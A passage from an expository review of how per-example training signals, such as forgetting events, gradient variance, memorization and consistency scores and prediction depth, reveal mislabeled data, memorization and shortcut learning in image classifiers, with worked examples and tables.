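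Experiments on real pictures agree with this account. Maini and colleagues built a dataset of 20 classes from CIFAR-100, which is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. Each new class combined five kinds of object, with 500 pictures of the most common kind and 32 of the rarest. An example's learning time in the first stage depended strongly on how common its kind was, but its second-split forgetting time hardly did. In another test, they combined MNIST with CIFAR-10 and mislabeled 10% of each. In the first stage, the network learned many correctly labeled photographs as slowly as mislabeled ones, because photographs are harder to learn than digits, but in the second stage it forgot the mislabeled ones much sooner.

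The method also worked on text, in a language model that classified film reviews as positive or negative. The sentences the paper lists as forgotten by the third epoch all had wrong labels. One of them, "The bottom line is the piece works brilliantly", was labeled negative.

If the aim is only to find wrong labels, however, the second stage adds less than one might expect. These are some of the AUCs that Maini and colleagues report with 10% of labels changed:

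| Measurement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forgetting events | 0.377 | 0.580 | 0.300 |
| Epoch from which the example stays learned | 0.973 | 0.740 | 0.700 |
| Number of epochs in which it is classified correctly | 0.998 | 0.900 | 0.899 |
| Average confidence in the given label | 0.965 | 0.947 | 0.860 |
| Second-split forgetting time | 0.997 | 0.938 | 0.865 |
| Learning and forgetting times combined | 0.998 | 0.958 | 0.926 |

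On CIFAR-10, a plain average of the network's confidence during ordinary training did slightly better than second-split forgetting time. The advantage of the second stage is that it avoids singling out useful examples for removal. When Maini and colleagues retrained the network on noisy data without the examples it had forgotten soonest, accuracy on new pictures improved. Removing the examples it had learned last did little better than removing examples at random, because many of the late-learned examples were rare but informative.

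The method depends on the second stage's learning rate. A large network learns the second half without forgetting the first if the rate is very low, and forgets everything if it is very high.

By the same mechanism, a network that relies on a shortcut should quickly forget minority examples, as if their labels were wrong. If the network relies on backgrounds, a gull in a forest resembles the many landbirds in forests in the second half, whose labels contradict the gull's. Maini and colleagues did see early forgetting of pictures with unusual backgrounds.

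### Variance of gradients

Forgetting events record only whether an answer is right. Agarwal, D'souza and Hooker (2020), in *Estimating Example Difficulty Using Variance of Gradients*, looked instead at which parts of a picture affect the answer, and at how much this changes during training. The calculation of VoG has four steps:

1. At each of K saved checkpoints, take the network's output for the picture's class, before the outputs are turned into probabilities, and compute its sensitivity to every pixel, the gradient S_t.
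2. For each pixel, average the gradients over the checkpoints: μ = (1/K) Σ S_t.
3. For each pixel, measure the spread around that average: (1/√K) Σ (S_t − μ)².
4. Average the result over all pixels, then standardize it against the other pictures in the same class.

Suppose one pixel has gradients of 1, 3, 1 and 3 at four checkpoints. The mean is 2, the squared deviations add up to 4, and the pixel's score is 4/√4 = 2. A pixel with a gradient of 2 at every checkpoint scores 0, even though the output depends on it just as much on average. The printed formula divides by √K, whereas an ordinary variance divides by K, but this doesn't change the ranking of examples scored with the same checkpoints.

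VoG needs only saved checkpoints, and Agarwal and colleagues found that as few as three gave a stable ranking on ImageNet. It also works without labels, since one can use the network's predicted class instead of the true one. Pictures with low scores tended to show the object centred on an uncluttered background. Those with high scores had cluttered backgrounds, unusual angles or extreme close-ups, and the network misclassified them more often.

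The meaning of a high VoG score changes during training. Agarwal and colleagues computed the score once from the first three epochs and once from the last three. Early in training, the test pictures with high VoG had lower error rates than the rest, and late in training they had higher ones. Their explanation is that the network's early changes mostly concern easy examples and its late changes mostly concern difficult ones. A high score is therefore not a sign of difficulty if the checkpoints come from the beginning of the run. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the reversal appeared only when they lowered the learning rate in the early stage, so it doesn't happen under every training setup.

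Among pictures of apples, those with the lowest early scores were disproportionately red, which Agarwal and colleagues interpret as an early colour bias in the network. They judged this by eye, for one class. Their interpretation is also hard to reconcile with the reversal, since a network that relied on redness should find red apples easy, and easy pictures should have high early scores.

Agarwal and colleagues directly tested whether VoG can identify memorized examples. They shuffled 20% of the training labels and trained until the network made no errors on the training set. On CIFAR-10, the mean VoG was 0.85 for examples with shuffled labels and 0.62 for the others. On CIFAR-100, the means were 0.82 and 0.54. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001). Agarwal and colleagues concluded that VoG can distinguish memorized examples from others.

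That conclusion is too strong for single examples. With 50,000 examples, even a small difference between averages is statistically significant. The scores overlap heavily: on CIFAR-10 the standard deviations were 0.75 and 0.54, both more than twice the difference between the means. If the scores followed normal distributions, a random example with a shuffled label would outscore a random one with its original label only about 60% of the time, where chance is 50%.

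### Agreement between the gradients of different examples

Gradient coherence measures whether a training step that helps one example also helps others. It compares many examples' gradients with respect to the network's parameters at one moment in training, whereas VoG follows one example's gradients with respect to its pixels across many checkpoints.

*On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (Chatterjee and Zielinski, 2022) defines coherence as the squared length of the average gradient divided by the average squared length of the individual gradients. Multiplying this ratio by m, the number of examples in the sample, gives roughly the number of examples, including itself, that an average example helps in one step. The product is m if all the gradients are identical and 1 if they are all perpendicular, because each example then helps only itself.

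Their smallest illustration has four training examples. Each has one private feature, and all four share a feature that predicts the label. At the start, each example's gradient has a component of 1 for its private feature and 1 for the shared one, so its squared length is 2. In the average gradient, the shared component is 1, but each private component is only 1/4. The squared length of the average is 1 + 4 × 1/16 = 1.25, and the coherence is 4 × 1.25/2 = 2.5. A small gradient step on one example lowers the loss on each of the other three by half as much as it lowers its own. The weight on the shared feature grows four times as fast as the weights on the private ones. Without the shared feature, the coherence is 1, and the model can only memorize the examples one by one.

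Chatterjee and Zielinski then trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and measured coherence on 50,000 of the dataset's images. Coherence began near 1, rose to about 40 within the first few epochs, stayed around 20 during most of the learning, and returned to about 1 at the end. When they replaced the images with random pixels, the network still fitted the training set, and coherence rose and fell in a similar way but with much lower values.

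That comparison concerns random pictures, which have nothing in common, rather than real pictures with wrong labels. In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) tested wrong labels more directly by randomly permuting 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels in MNIST, reasoning that wrong labels make similar examples less similar. The theory predicts that the examples with unchanged labels will reinforce one another, so the network will learn them first, as Arpit and colleagues observed.

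The size of the coherence value alone does not always distinguish memorization. When Chatterjee and Zielinski repeated the experiment with AlexNet, an older image network, coherence on random pixels reached a surprisingly high peak, though the peak came later in training and was lower than on real pictures. In the first few layers, coherence stayed close to 1 for random pixels and was much higher for real pictures, while in the last layers the two were comparable. They attribute the peak to averaging over the whole network. *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes their earlier work, which called the connection between coherence and generalization "complicated".

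A more basic problem with shortcuts is that learning the background in Waterbirds should produce high coherence, just as learning about the birds would. In the illustration with four examples, the arithmetic is the same whether the shared feature is core or spurious. Chatterjee and Zielinski prove that high coherence limits the gap between the training loss and the loss on new examples *from the same source*, where a shortcut works too.

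Coherence also takes a lot of extra computation to record, because training normally computes only the average gradient of a batch. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) uses the same word for a quantity that is easier to compute: how much of the loss decrease predicted by the gradients over a series of steps actually occurred. An ordinary training log is enough to calculate it, but it measures whether successive steps agree, not whether different examples do.

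### From the size of an error to the whole loss curve

Some measurements use only the size of an example's error and ignore the direction of its gradient. *Deep Learning on a Data Diet* (Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite, 2021) defines the EL2N score as the expected length of the vector p − y at a given point in training, where p holds the network's probabilities for each class and y is the correct answer. For a picture with three possible classes, of which the first is correct, y = (1, 0, 0). If p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the length is √(0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01), or about 0.37. If the network favours a wrong class, with p = (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), the length is about 1.21, out of a maximum of √2.

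Paul and colleagues derived the EL2N score from the length of an example's gradient, which limits how much that example can affect the others in one training step. After a few epochs, the length of the error approximates the length of the gradient well. "Expected" means an average over random starting parameters and data orderings, and they used ten runs. Scores from a single run worked less well, so EL2N is not quite a single-run measurement, although each run can be short. Using scores from early in training, they discarded the lower-scoring half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy.

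Paul and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 examples by their scores at epoch 10 and trained networks on different 40% slices of the ranking. Accuracy improved as the slice moved towards harder, higher-scoring examples, but the best slice left out about 500 with the highest scores. When they randomized 10% of the labels, the best slice left out more of the top scorers. The highest-scoring examples were mislabeled, unrepresentative, or had odd angles or unusual backgrounds.

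Fazla and Hashemi define cumulative sample loss as an example's average loss over the whole run, (1/T) Σ ℓ_t, where ℓ_t is its loss at the end of epoch t and T is the number of epochs. An example with losses of 2.3, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 scores 0.75. One with losses of 2.3, 2.2, 1.5 and 0.2 scores 1.55, although the network has almost fitted it by the end. Researchers use this average as a substitute for the memorization score, which takes more compute because it compares networks trained with and without an example. Researchers disagree about how well such substitutes work. Paul and colleagues found that memorization scores on CIFAR-100 did not correlate with EL2N or with forgetting counts.

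An average also discards the order of the losses. Losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 and 2.3 would again give 0.75, but for an example that the network learned immediately and then forgot. *Dataset Cartography* (2020) keeps more information by describing each example with several statistics, including the average probability of its label over the epochs and how much that probability varies.

Other methods use the entire loss trajectory. In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022) record losses throughout training for small sets of examples of known kinds, such as typical, atypical and mislabeled pictures. A classifier then assigns every other example to the kind with the most similar loss curves.

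*An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images* (2026) extracts features from the loss sequences and sorts all pictures into two clusters without using known examples, on the grounds that losses on correctly labeled pictures decline in a similar way while losses on mislabeled ones stay high or fluctuate. *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit* (2025) describes S2L, a method for language models that groups training texts by their loss trajectories on a small model and then draws equally from every group. S2L uses the groups only to choose a varied training set, so the groups don't have to be interpreted.

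Loss trajectories can distinguish examples that have the same average loss, but someone still has to interpret each curve shape. A classifier like that of Siddiqui and colleagues can identify only the kinds of example its designers supplied. For it to recognize a shortcut's minority examples, they would have to supply some, which requires already knowing the shortcut.

### Rare examples and wrong labels

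Most of these measurements don't distinguish mislabeled examples from correctly labeled but rare ones. A developer should correct or remove the mislabeled examples, but keep the rare ones and perhaps collect more like them. If a training set contains only one picture of a seaplane, a model may have to memorize it to classify other seaplanes correctly. Paul and colleagues warn against discarding high-scoring examples without held-out data to check the result.

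The same confusion appears in otherwise very different measurements. When Toneva and colleagues added heavy pixel noise to 20% of the CIFAR-10 pictures without changing their labels, the distribution of forgetting events resembled the one produced by wrong labels. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) measured how sharply the loss curves around each example, averaged over training. The examples with the highest curvature were a mixture of unusual pictures, wrong labels and conflicting cases. Among the conflicting cases they discovered duplicate pictures with different labels in CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but only by looking at the pictures that the measurement had picked out.

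In *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024) tested 13 such scores on eight kinds of planted difficulty, including wrong labels, altered textures, unrelated pictures, and objects that were enlarged or partly out of frame. Labels changed uniformly at random, which most earlier studies had used, were among the easiest to detect. Plausible label errors, such as an automobile labeled "truck", and unusual views of correctly labeled objects were harder to detect. Scores based on the network's confidence during training did best overall. But in the main tests each dataset contained only one kind of planted difficulty, so any example that stood out was likely to be of that kind. Seedat and colleagues state that a developer cannot use the scores to determine which kind a dataset contains.

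A high loss, a late first success and repeated forgetting all show that the rest of the data does little to help the model learn an example. They don't show whether the other examples contradict it or are merely unlike it. Second-split forgetting separates the two cases by training the model further on new data, which may or may not contradict the example.

*Neural Relation Graph* (2023) calculates a relation score between pairs of examples at several checkpoints within a single training run. In its illustration, a mislabeled image has mostly negative scores with the rest of the data, while an outlier's scores stay close to zero.

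Minority examples of a shortcut have both properties. A gull in a forest is rare, and its label conflicts with those of landbirds in forests, which a network that relies on backgrounds treats as similar. Even methods that can tell rare examples from wrong labels may therefore flag it as mislabeled. A developer who cleaned the dataset by deleting every flagged example could remove the pictures that train the network to use the bird instead of the background.

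## Retraining many models to score each example: consistency, memorization and reliability

Loss curves and forgetting counts are only indirect evidence of how much the rest of the data supports an example's label. The direct test is to leave the example out, retrain the network and see whether it still gives that label. Training is partly random, so the result from one retrained network is weak evidence. Researchers therefore train many networks and compare the proportions that give the label.

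### The memorization score

Feldman and Zhang (2020) ran this test on a large scale in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, using a definition that Feldman had proposed a year earlier. Let S be the training set and h a network that comes out of training. For example i, with input x_i and label y_i, the memorization score is

mem(i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i after training on S] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i after training on S without i].

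The probabilities are over the random parts of training, such as the starting parameters. If 98% of the networks trained with a picture and 20% of those trained without it classify it correctly, its score is 0.98 − 0.20 = 0.78. A picture that 99% of networks get right in both cases scores 0.

The literal definition requires a separate set of retrained networks for every example. Estimating each score to within about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 networks per example, or five million for a dataset of 50,000. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data. Each network counts as "trained with" the examples it received and "trained without" the rest, so the same networks can be used to score every example. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, which puts each picture in about 2,800 training sets and leaves it out of about 1,200. For the picture above, the sampling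 error would be about 0.01. The estimate describes training sets 30% smaller than the real one, so it differs slightly from the original quantity.

On ImageNet, about 32% of the training pictures scored at least 0.3. High-scoring pictures were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled ones. Removing that 32% lowered accuracy on new pictures by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang also found 1,015 pairs in which training on a memorized picture clearly raised accuracy on a particular test picture. The two pictures usually looked alike, and the strongest pairs were nearly always close duplicates or photographs from the same set. A memorized example can therefore help a network classify new pictures, but only a few that closely resemble it.

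They also tried a faster method that failed. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, kept its internal features, and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster but found only 38 pictures with scores above 0.25, while full retraining found 18,099. That first network had already trained on the pictures that were later left out, and most of the memorization was in its features.

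### The consistency score

In *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used only the networks that had not trained on the example. For an input x with label y, and a random training set D of n examples that excludes it, they define

C_n(x, y) = the average over D of Pr[a network trained on D gives x the label y].

The C-score is the average of C_n over different values of n. For the smaller datasets, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks at each of nine training-set sizes, from 10% to 90% of the data. An example has a high C-score if networks classify it correctly even after training on little data.

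At a single size, C_n is the second term of the memorization score. Networks usually fit nearly all of their training examples, so the first term is close to 1 and the memorization score is close to 1 − C_n. For the picture with a memorization score of 0.78, C_n is 0.20 and 1 − C_n is 0.80. The approximation fails for examples that the network cannot fit even when trained on them, because both terms are then low.

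Jiang and colleagues compare low-scoring examples to irregular verbs. Children who have learned to add "-ed" say "goed", and hearing more regular verbs can strengthen the mistake. Similarly, even networks trained on 90% of the data sometimes classified the lowest-ranked pictures correctly less often than chance, because regularities in the other pictures led them to the wrong answer.

A low C-score can mean that networks give the same wrong answer or that their answers differ. Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) separated these cases in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*. They trained 250 networks, each on a random 90% of CIFAR-10, and recorded the most common answer for each left-out picture and the share of networks that gave it. Some pictures had a C-score near zero because almost every network gave the same wrong answer, typically settling on it in the early layers.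 A left-out truck labeled "frog" should show this pattern, since the networks will classify it as a truck, while an unrecognisable blur should produce varied answers.

### How well one run predicts the scores

Jiang and colleagues expected learning speed to predict the C-score, because when examples have similar gradients, training on one helps the network learn the others. This expectation could have been wrong, because learning speed is measured on training examples and the C-score on held-out ones.

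On CIFAR-10, they averaged the network's probability for the correct label from the start of training onwards. This average's rank correlation with the C-score peaked at about 0.9, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The number of forgetting events correlated slightly less strongly and took more epochs to become informative, since a network cannot forget an example before learning it. Measures of how close a picture was to others in raw pixels barely correlated with the C-score.

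Zhao and Triantafillou (2024) made a similar comparison with the memorization score in *Scalability of memorization-based machine unlearning*. These are some of their rank correlations:

| Cheap measure | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of the correct label | −0.80 | −0.91 |
| Share of epochs with a correct answer | −0.71 | −0.89 |
| Curvature of the loss around the example | 0.69 | 0.70 |
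| Change in output after further training on unseen data | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The first two correlations are negative because networks are slow to learn the examples they memorize. On CIFAR-100, computing the average probability added about eight and a half minutes, whereas their figures imply nearly eight months of computing for the memorization scores.

Some measures of learning speed do less well, as Paul and colleagues' results for EL2N and forgetting counts showed. In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) describe the correlation as only moderate for the training step from which an example stays learned. An average over the whole run may work better because it uses more of the training history than one early error or a single training step.

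The choice of optimizer also affects how well learning speed distinguishes examples. Jiang and colleagues grouped CIFAR-10 pictures by C-score and tracked each group's accuracy. With ordinary stochastic gradient descent, the groups' accuracies were far apart early in training, and the network hardly learned the lowest-scoring pictures while the learning rate was high. With Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each parameter, the network learned the groups at more similar speeds.

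### How repeatable the scores are

Scores that average thousands of networks are stable. When Feldman and Zhang repeated their estimate with a new set of 2,000 networks, they identified nearly the same pictures as memorized, and other architectures gave similar results. Jiang and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.91 between C-scores from four convolutional networks, then the standard type for images.

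Scores from a few runs are much less reliable. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) trained the same network 40 times on CIFAR-10 and compared a range of scores, including average loss, forgetting events, EL2N and VoG. They averaged each score over five runs, then did the same with five other runs. Between the two averages, the median picture moved 1,500 to 5,000 places in the ranking (3–10% of the dataset), depending on the score. If a developer used such averages to split the pictures into an easier and a harder half, 5–20% of them would switch halves when the runs were repeated. Scores usually varied most between runs for hard examples, which are the ones a search for memorization is meant to find.

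Kwok and colleagues also found that a single underlying dimension, which they interpret as general difficulty, accounted for about 85% of the variation among the scores. This makes it harder to tell shortcuts from memorization by combining several scores, since they mostly measure the same thing. But the analysis covered only pictures that the networks trained on, and the agreement that Baldock and colleagues measured on left-out pictures may contain different information.

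More encouragingly, per-example scores can carry information about the network as well as the data. Kwok and colleagues selected the eight pictures whose difficulty depended most on the type of network. For most of the scores, the values on those eight pictures were enough to tell two architectures apart without error. But the classifier was trained on 20 runs of each known architecture, and a similar test for shortcuts would need runs already known to rely on a shortcut.

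The scores also depend on the task. Kozal and colleagues calculated memorization scores for images from ten CIFAR-100 classes and found that the scores were lower when the networks trained on only those ten classes than when they trained on all 100. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean different things on different datasets.

In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) studied repeatability in fine-tuning, where a network trained on one task is trained further on another. They fine-tuned a convolutional network and a transformer on retinal scans and on photographs of 200 bird species. After every epoch, they checked whether the network classified each training picture correctly. They then fitted an exponential curve, e^(−λt), to each picture's record, where t is the number of epochs since the network first classified the picture correctly. A larger λ means faster forgetting.

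Across ten runs with the same training pictures but different random seeds, the rank correlation of λ between two runs of one architecture averaged 0.37 to 0.59, depending on the dataset and architecture. Between the two architectures, it was only 0.30 on the scans and 0.19 on the birds. How easily a network forgets a picture therefore depends partly on the picture, but a single run measures this unreliably. For the number of forgetting events, the correlation between runs was 0.37 to 0.56, well below the 0.89 that Toneva and colleagues found when training from scratch on CIFAR-10.

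The exponential curve assumes that a network learns a picture and then gradually loses it, but only 0.1–0.8% of pictures were learned and then lost for good. More than half of the pictures were never forgotten, and the networks relearned nearly all the others. Among pictures forgotten at least once, the chance of forgetting in a given epoch was 2–5%, and the chance of relearning was 47–70%. In practice, λ mostly indicates whether the network ever forgot the picture.

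An earlier version of the study reported that forgetting was not reproducible at all. Daga and Ramu traced this to an error in their analysis. Each seed had produced a different selection of training pictures, but they had matched the records by row number, so they were comparing different pictures. Matching by file name raised the correlations from 0.00–0.14 to 0.35–0.53.

### Manufacturing a high score

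Some researchers have proposed using influence measures such as the memorization score to price training data, arguing that a few highly memorized examples can matter a great deal to a model. Sellers would then profit from raising their scores. *Efficiently Attacking Memorization Scores* (Do, Chandrasekaran and Alabi, 2025) showed that raising them is easy. The paper's best method treats an image as a matrix of pixel values, computes its pseudoinverse (a version of the matrix inverse that exists for every matrix), rescales the result to valid pixel values and keeps the original label. The seller does not need to know anything about the other data or how the buyer calculates the score.

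With ten altered pictures in CIFAR-10 and one common network, the average memorization score rose by 0.43 from a starting value of 0.23. With 1,000 pictures it rose by only 0.09, perhaps because the network could learn each altered picture partly from the others. The attack also raised substitutes for the score that need less computation, including ones based on the loss curvature and on the network's confidence during training. Accuracy on new pictures did not fall significantly, so a buyer would not notice the attack from the model's performance. Do and colleagues trained only 100 networks for each scoring run, far fewer than Feldman and Zhang, but the changes for small sets of altered pictures are large enough that this hardly matters.

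When Do and colleagues altered pictures just enough to push them across the network's decision boundary, the scores hardly changed. The pseudoinverse pictures look meaningless to a person, so a buyer who inspected the highest-scoring examples would probably notice them. Do and colleagues object that nobody can inspect a large dataset by hand. They also use a theorem to argue that any sufficiently accurate training method will be open to such attacks unless it limits how much a single example can change the result.

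The models did memorize the altered pictures, so the score measured memorization correctly. But a high score doesn't show that an example is valuable or that it represents a rare but genuine case. Anyone who buys, keeps or deletes data based on these scores needs separate evidence about what the examples are.

Do and colleagues tried only to raise scores. To lower an example's score, a supplier would have to make other examples support it, for instance by putting the same small mark on many pictures with the same label. Networks could then use the mark as a shortcut.

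### Why shortcuts look consistent

Removing one picture of a gull over the sea, or even a random 30% of the data, leaves the shortcut intact. A random 70% of the Waterbirds training set contains about 3,360 pictures. The background still matches the bird in about 95% of them, and only about 39 show a waterbird on land. Every retrained network is therefore likely to use the background, so pictures with matching backgrounds get high consistency scores and low memorization scores.

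Bayat and colleagues proved an extreme version of this for a linear model in the setting of their simulation. As the dataset grows, the model classifies every training example correctly. If there is enough noise to memorize and the spurious feature is strong enough, the model nevertheless classifies left-out examples by the spurious feature alone. The table compares the resulting scores with those of a model that learns the intended rule:

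| What the model learns | Example | Correct if included | Correct if left out | Memorization score | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut plus memorization | Majority | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Shortcut plus memorization | Minority | 100% | 0% | 1 | 0 |
| Intended rule | Either | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1 |

On majority examples, the scores are identical whether the model learns the shortcut or the intended rule.

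Real networks are less extreme. The Waterbirds network classified all its training pictures correctly, but 60% of new pictures from its worst group. Its accuracy on left-out pictures from that group should be similar, so their average memorization score should be about 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) attributes this gap between training and test accuracy on minority examples to memorization by a small portion of the network's neurons.

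The C-score may even favour shortcuts over the intended rule. It averages over training sets of different sizes, so an example scores higher if networks can learn to classify it from little data, and a simple background may take fewer pictures to learn than the shape of a bird. The notion of similarity behind the score can also favour shortcuts. When Fazla and Hashemi looked for Waterbirds pictures that networks represented as similar, they found pairs with matching backgrounds and very different birds, both in a network trained on Waterbirds and in CLIP, a general-purpose model of images and text.

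The memorization score can mislead in the same direction. In a theoretical study of large networks, Sagawa and colleagues analysed a case where the core feature is noisier than the spurious one. In this case, a model that relies more on the core feature and less on the spurious one has to memorize more majority examples, because it would misclassify some of them using the core feature alone. A developer who chose the training method with less memorization of majority examples could therefore choose the one whose model relies on the shortcut.

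Predictions on left-out data are more useful for finding minority examples, and Bayat and colleagues use them for this purpose. They split the data randomly in half, train one network on each half, and use each network to classify the half it wasn't trained on. They then train a new network on all the data, with a correction that lowers the loss on examples the first two got right and raises it on those they got wrong, so that training puts more weight on the errors. On Waterbirds, this raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.4% with ordinary training to 88.1%, without using any information about backgrounds.

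The method needs only two preliminary networks instead of thousands, but it assumes that their mistakes come from a shortcut and not from wrong labels. It also cannot work without minority examples that those networks get wrong.

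## Planting shortcuts in image classifiers

Researchers can study memorization by mislabeling some training examples, because a network can fit those only by memorizing them. To study shortcuts, they similarly plant one in the training data, for example by putting a white patch in a different place for each class or by choosing pictures so that the background usually matches the label. They then test the network on pictures where the planted feature is missing or misleading to see how much it relied on the shortcut, and check whether any measurement taken during training would have predicted this reliance.

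### How prediction depth works

Prediction depth, which Baldock and colleagues introduced, measures how early in its sequence of layers a network settles on an answer. Each layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, and two pictures with similar lists are similar as far as that layer is concerned. The calculation has three steps:

1. Run the training pictures through the network and store the list of numbers that each layer produces for each picture.
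2. Run the picture of interest through the network. At each layer, starting with the raw pixels, find the 30 training pictures with the most similar lists and take the most common label among them.
3. Compare these labels with the network's final answer. The prediction depth is the first layer from which they all match it.

Suppose the final answer is "waterbird" and the neighbours' labels from layer 0 (the raw pixels) to layer 5 are landbird, waterbird, landbird, waterbird, waterbird and waterbird. The depth is 3, because that is the first layer from which all the labels match the final answer.

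The comparison uses the network's own answer, right or wrong, so the picture needs no label. Baldock and colleagues found that networks learn pictures with a low depth sooner on average, and that networks trained on different parts of the data tend to agree about them. The depths from a single network therefore contain some of the information in a consistency score, which is computed from thousands of networks.

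### Shortcuts that are easier or harder than the task

Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Distribution Shift*, propose that a spurious feature does harm only if the network finds it easier than the core feature. They tested this with "Dominoes", pictures made of two smaller pictures stacked on top of each other. The top half was the spurious feature and the bottom half the core feature, and in training both predicted the label perfectly. The halves came from CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), with two classes from each. After training a ResNet-18 on each combination, they blacked out the top half of new pictures and measured accuracy on the core half alone. The numbers in brackets are mean prediction depths:

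| Spurious half | Core half | Accuracy with both halves | Accuracy with core half only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.12% | 98.95% |
| MNIST (2.2) | Fashion-MNIST (3.9) | 99.95% | 50.75% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | KMNIST (5.0) | 98.91% | 98.30% |
| MNIST (2.2) | KMNIST (5.0) | 99.97% | 50.48% |
| CIFAR-10 (6.8) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.74% | 99.5% |
| KMNIST with a white patch (1.1) | MNIST (2.2) | 99.97% | 68.78% |

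The network did not use the spurious half when it was harder than the core half. When the spurious half was easier, accuracy on the core half usually fell to about 50%, which is chance. Accuracy with both halves was always almost perfect, so the two outcomes would have looked the same on an ordinary held-out test.

The last row is less clear. The two depths are close together, and accuracy across the four runs had a standard deviation of 20 points. Murali and colleagues conclude that when two features are about equally easy, the random starting parameters affect which one the network uses. Depth therefore predicts the outcome only when the gap between depths is large. Lim and colleagues' result with small birds is a further complication, because the network came to rely on the background even though it had not learned the background faster than the true labels.

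As with the stars and moons, one half is spurious only because the researchers decided it was. Depth can help show that the network in the second row uses the digits, but it can't show that the network should have used the clothing.

Whether a feature is easy to learn also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues train networks to classify digits as even or odd, using a training set in which every even digit has a white patch in the bottom left corner and every odd digit has one in the bottom right. A multilayer perceptron, a simple network with a separate weight for each pixel, learns to use the patch and performs badly when the patches move to random corners. A Deep Sets network cuts the picture into pieces, processes each piece separately and combines the results without regard to position. It therefore cannot distinguish a left patch from a right one, and the patch does not harm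 its performance. A score of how easy the patch is to learn could not be correct for both networks if it were calculated from the pictures alone.

### An early peak in the depth plot

Murali and colleagues trained one VGG16, an older image network, on ordinary KMNIST and another on a version where the position of a white patch revealed which of the ten characters was shown. The depth plot, which shows how many pictures have each prediction depth, had a mean of 5.25 without the patch and 1.06 with it. On the original pictures, the first network was right about 98% of the time and the second about 8%, slightly below chance.

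During training, the network has not yet settled on some pictures, so in two-class tasks they called a picture's depth undefined if the neighbours' vote was almost evenly split at any of the last three layers. Pictures that the network can classify in its early layers appear in the plot almost immediately, while the depth of harder ones stays undefined for longer. In all their datasets with known shortcuts, the plot showed a peak at the early layers within two epochs.

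The most realistic tests used chest X-rays. In one dataset, the X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from a public online collection and the rest from a hospital archive. In a second dataset, 90% of the pneumonia cases came from one source and 90% of the healthy cases from another. A network could do well on either dataset by recognising where an X-ray came from. In both cases, the depth plot of a 121-layer network had a very high peak in the first four layers. Grad-CAM, a method for finding the parts of an image that most affect the output, highlighted areas outside the lungs.

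The third dataset contained a naturally occurring shortcut. The task was to detect pneumothorax, in which air escapes from a lung and the lung can collapse. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, so a network can recognise patients who are already being treated. After one epoch, the plot had peaks at layers 4, 40 and 88. The first two hardly changed afterwards, while the peak at layer 88 grew as the network learned to classify more of the difficult images. Grad-CAM showed that the early layers were responding to drains and other irrelevant marks. The trained network distinguished patients with pneumothorax from healthy ones with an AUC of 0.94 when the pneumothorax patients had drains and 0.74 when they didn't.

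Murali and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell cows from birds in photographs where 90% of the cows stood on grass and 90% of the birds were on water. The plot peaked at the first layer, and accuracy was only 59.9% on test pictures that reversed the backgrounds. When they balanced the backgrounds in the training set, the depths increased and accuracy rose to 80.2%.

This is good evidence that planted shortcuts change the plot and that the change comes early, but weaker evidence that the plot can be used as a detector. The peaks in the X-ray plots are suspicious because radiologists find these diagnoses hard. Ordinary MNIST digits have a mean depth of only 2.2 because they are easy, so a developer who did not know how hard a task should be could not tell an easy task from a hard one with a shortcut. Murali and colleagues set no threshold for a suspicious peak, so there is no false-alarm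 rate to report. They also relied on people to judge whether the highlighted areas were relevant.

The method may also miss subtle shortcuts. As an alternative to depth that needs less computation, Murali and colleagues measured the uncertainty of a group of very small networks. This detected the white patch and simple marks on the X-rays but missed the chest drains. Even when they trained one of these small networks to recognise drains, its AUC was only 0.58. A drain is a fairly complicated object, and a shortcut that was even harder to recognise might produce no early peak.

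### Where in the network the shortcut is

Murali and colleagues explain the early peak by saying that the first layers learn the easy features. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, tested which layers cause the damage. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained one copy on clean pictures, where the planted feature was random, and another on skewed pictures, where it almost always matched the label. They also trained hybrids that shared their early blocks with the clean copy and learned the rest from skewed pictures. If a hybrid makes fewer errors on clean test pictures than the network trained only on skewed pictures, the difference measures how much the early blocks contributed to what Tsoy and Konstantinov call encoding the spurious feature.

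For Waterbirds and a ResNet-18, the clean network had an error rate of 2.1% and the skewed one 18.2%. With the first three blocks clean and the last three skewed, the error would be about 12%, so the first half of the network accounts for 37% of the damage. This share varied widely across their datasets and networks. These are the totals for the first three blocks:

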